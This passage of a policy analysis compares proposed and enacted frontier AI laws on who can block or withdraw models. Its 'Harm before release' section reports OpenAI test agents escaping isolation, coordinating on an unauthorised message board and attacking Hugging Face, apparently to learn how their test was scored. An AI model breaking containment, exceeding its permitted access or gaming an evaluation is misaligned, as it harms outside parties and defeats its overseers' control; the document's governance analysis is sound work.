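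The trigger is also looser than the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material", without giving a minimum probability. If a model had a 0.5% chance each year of contributing to a $2 billion cyberattack, its expected harm would be $10 million a year. That might be tiny compared with its benefits, yet a secretary could argue that the risk is present, foreseeable and material. The bill requires independent auditors, but not the secretary, to consider whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

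The secretary would in effect have the last word. The secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need that official's agreement. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the secretary has already published methods for making one, so a secretary who published none could avoid the requirement. A judge could set aside a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

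These terms come from the July text, which would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revised version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and no revised bill text had appeared by late November.

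This is how the main rules and proposals compared in early December:

| Rule and status | Who decides first | What triggers state power | If officials do nothing | Grounds for refusal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developer | The Commission thinks a restriction is needed | The model stays available | Breach of duties or systemic risk | EU courts |
| China's filing rules, in force | Regulator | A planned launch to the Chinese public | No launch | Mainly unlawful content and security | General administrative law |
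| California, New York and Illinois, passed | Developer | A breach of disclosure or audit duties | The release goes ahead | None, but the state can fine | Courts, over penalties |
| MONITOR Act, proposed | Licensing authority | A planned release | No release | The model doesn't qualify for a licence | Unclear |
| American AI Security Act, in committee | NSA | A planned release or a substantial change | Release allowed after the deadline | The developer hasn't followed NSA recommendations | Unclear |
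| FRONTIER Act, in committee, under revision | Developer | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The release goes ahead | The same finding | Hearing, then federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act, in committee | Developer | A serious incident | The system keeps running | Danger of catastrophic harm | Unclear |
| Senate draft, no text | Developer | Government judges a model unsafe | The release goes ahead | Catastrophic risk | Federal court |

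### More transparency or an easier override?

The state laws add transparency but barely change how hard it is to override a developer. Warner's proposal seems to do the same, since testing a model doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop it. Senator Cantwell's October framework would go further by having independent auditors verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. If a failed audit blocked the release, the framework would be an approval regime with private auditors.

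The MONITOR Act and the American AI Security Act would make an override much easier, because officials could stop a release by withholding permission or making demands. The Kill Switch Act would also make an override much easier, but only after something had gone wrong. In the central bank model, an easier override and more transparency have opposite effects on expectations, so a bill that combines them could raise or lower them.

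The FRONTIER Act is such a combination. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" backed by strong enforcement. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model, and the largest developers would also need a licensed auditor. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

The rules for these auditors could lead them to warn too often. An auditor can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be too dangerous, but not if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. An auditor may therefore be safest listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

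The FRONTIER Act would make an override easier on paper, since no statute now explicitly lets the commerce secretary suspend a model for being dangerous. But in June, the secretary took two models offline in an evening with a letter, and the bill's procedure demands more than that letter did. That procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could perhaps avoid it by giving another reason, such as a foreign government's access to the model.

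Anthropic's draft bill would make an override harder still, because a judge would have to order the suspension. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who thinks the draft's shutdown and rule-making powers are much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. Bullock concedes that weakening them might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the executive, because they are the powers a president who disliked a particular company could most easily abuse. Mowshowitz rejects that trade-off, and thinks Anthropic is more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it can enforce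 them against everyone.

### Harm before release

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack and had meant to keep them isolated. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's own report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

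Government control over releases couldn't have prevented the breach that OpenAI disclosed, because the test used a model that the company hadn't released. The Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced two days after the disclosure, might not cover a similar incident either. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

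Other rules have similar gaps. The EU's AI Act largely exempts testing and development before a model reaches the market. The state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A break-in that exposed data but hurt nobody might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act is better because losing control of a model is enough to require a report. Its emergency orders can also cover development and internal use, but the secretary can't stop an attack that the developer hasn't noticed.

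Rules for containing models during tests would do more. If a developer runs 1,000 dangerous tests a year and each has a 0.1% chance of letting a model escape, the chance of at least one escape that year is about 63%. Better isolation that cut the risk per test to 0.01% would lower the yearly chance to about 10%. A ministry could not approve 1,000 tests one by one, but it could inspect and license the testing facility, as governments do with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

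Everyday internal use needs other checks. Developers' staff use these models to write code, run experiments and help train the next model, and a compromised model could insert flaws into that work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that California requires quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and that the EU's code of practice asks how a developer has used a model. Neither specifies what information to give. Charnock and colleagues would have developers report, for example, how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would share sensitive details only with regulators and trusted outsiders, partly because public evidence that one company was automating its research faster could push its rivals to do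 the same.

Requiring approval only for releases could make the risks from internal use worse. A developer that has to wait 60 days for permission can use the model internally during that time, when fewer outsiders can see what it does.

The Hugging Face breach shows that control over releases comes too late to prevent some harms. The reasons for state responsibility still hold, because outsiders bore the harm and the developer's own controls failed. But only the developer can watch its systems minute by minute, so the government would have to exercise its responsibility by setting conditions for tests and internal use and inspecting whether the developer meets them.

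### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a withdrawal order has little effect. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, but not someone who downloaded the weights independently. The order would also cover modified copies and later models trained on the suspended model's output, but it would still bind only the same people.

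The Kill Switch Act would leave out many open-weight models. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that gives its model away may never earn that much from it. Read literally, the revenue test would also exclude a new system during its first year on sale.

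The best time to control the release of a model's weights is just before the developer publishes them. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights as a substantial modification of the model, so the developer has to assess the risks again and publish a new report. A stricter law could require the developer to first offer the model through its own computers for several months, and then let the government test a version without safeguards. The American AI Security Act, by contrast, would let the developer publish the weights if the government missed its deadline.

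After a developer publishes a model, a government can ask websites to remove the file, but anyone who kept a copy can upload it again. The government can also protect likely targets by helping hospitals and water companies fix their software, or by having laboratories check DNA orders for dangerous sequences. These protections work no matter who released the model, including developers the government cannot compel.

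Open weights therefore strengthen the case for giving government the final decision before publication, and leave that power with almost no value afterwards. The exception is a model no more dangerous than one people can already download.

### Foreign models a few months behind

A government controls access to its own market more easily than it controls what the rest of the world builds. The EU and China can each keep an American model out of their own markets, but neither can stop the developer from selling it elsewhere, and governments there may not restrict it. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for controlling deployment, overseeing open models or reporting incidents.

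If foreign developers are only months behind, an American refusal to allow a model's release delays its capabilities by only months, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it. Suppose a new model finds software flaws that would let criminals do $1 billion of damage a month until defenders fix them, which takes four months. Releasing the model to the public immediately would lead to $4 billion of damage. If the government blocks the public release but lets defenders use the model, they can fix the flaws before a foreign equivalent appears six months later and prevent the damage. If it blocks defenders too, the same $4 billion of damage happens six months later.

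Governments can also restrict access to computing power, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe a revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, that would permanently bar Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. In November the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Such controls can lengthen the US lead, but developers also learn to do more with fewer chips.

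That progress also undermines the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and officials may raise this figure but not lower it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A foreign or small American developer could then build a model that is as dangerous as today's best but that the bill doesn't cover. Letting officials lower the threshold or add a capability test would fix this.

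At home, the government can also restrict what it buys. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but it wouldn't affect private companies or criminals.

Foreign competition weakens the case for a long refusal, because the protection lasts only until foreign developers catch up, while the lost benefits keep growing. But that is no reason to prefer the developer's judgement, since a developer that holds back a model out of caution gains the same few months of protection. The government may even be better placed to impose a short delay that gives defenders a head start, because it can coordinate the defenders and make every American developer wait.

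### Changes after approval

A developer may update a model many times after release, connect it to new tools or let customers retrain it. If it made weekly changes and each needed a 30-day review, the approved version would always be at least four weeks old. The American AI Security Act would therefore require a new review only after a substantial modification. The FRONTIER Act leaves officials to define the term but gives examples, such as adding a feature or letting customers fine-tune the model.

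Small updates can add up to a substantial change. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at a dangerous task, and each of 20 updates adds one percentage point. If the law counts only the change from the previous version, no update looks substantial, even though the success rate reaches 25%. If it counts the change since the last version that officials reviewed, and sets the limit at five points, the sixth update triggers a review.

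The FRONTIER Act also relies on auditors to notice when an earlier assessment no longer holds. An auditor would then have seven days to report the problem to the government and the developer, and the developer would have up to 21 days to send the government a full response. A developer that updates its model weekly could release three more versions in those 21 days. If the danger were urgent, the secretary could issue an emergency order sooner.

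For a model that runs on the developer's own computers, continuous monitoring and a power to withdraw the model would work better than repeated approvals. The first approval therefore matters less, which is an argument against any system that assigns most of its staff to reviews before release. It isn't an argument against state responsibility itself, because a developer that relied only on its own tests before release would miss the same changes.

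A customer can connect an approved model to its own software, give it passwords and let it run for days without the developer or the government knowing. The organisation using the model is best placed to prevent harm from such uses. A hospital or a bank can limit what the model may do on its network, and its regulator can check those limits without deciding whether the developer should have released the model.
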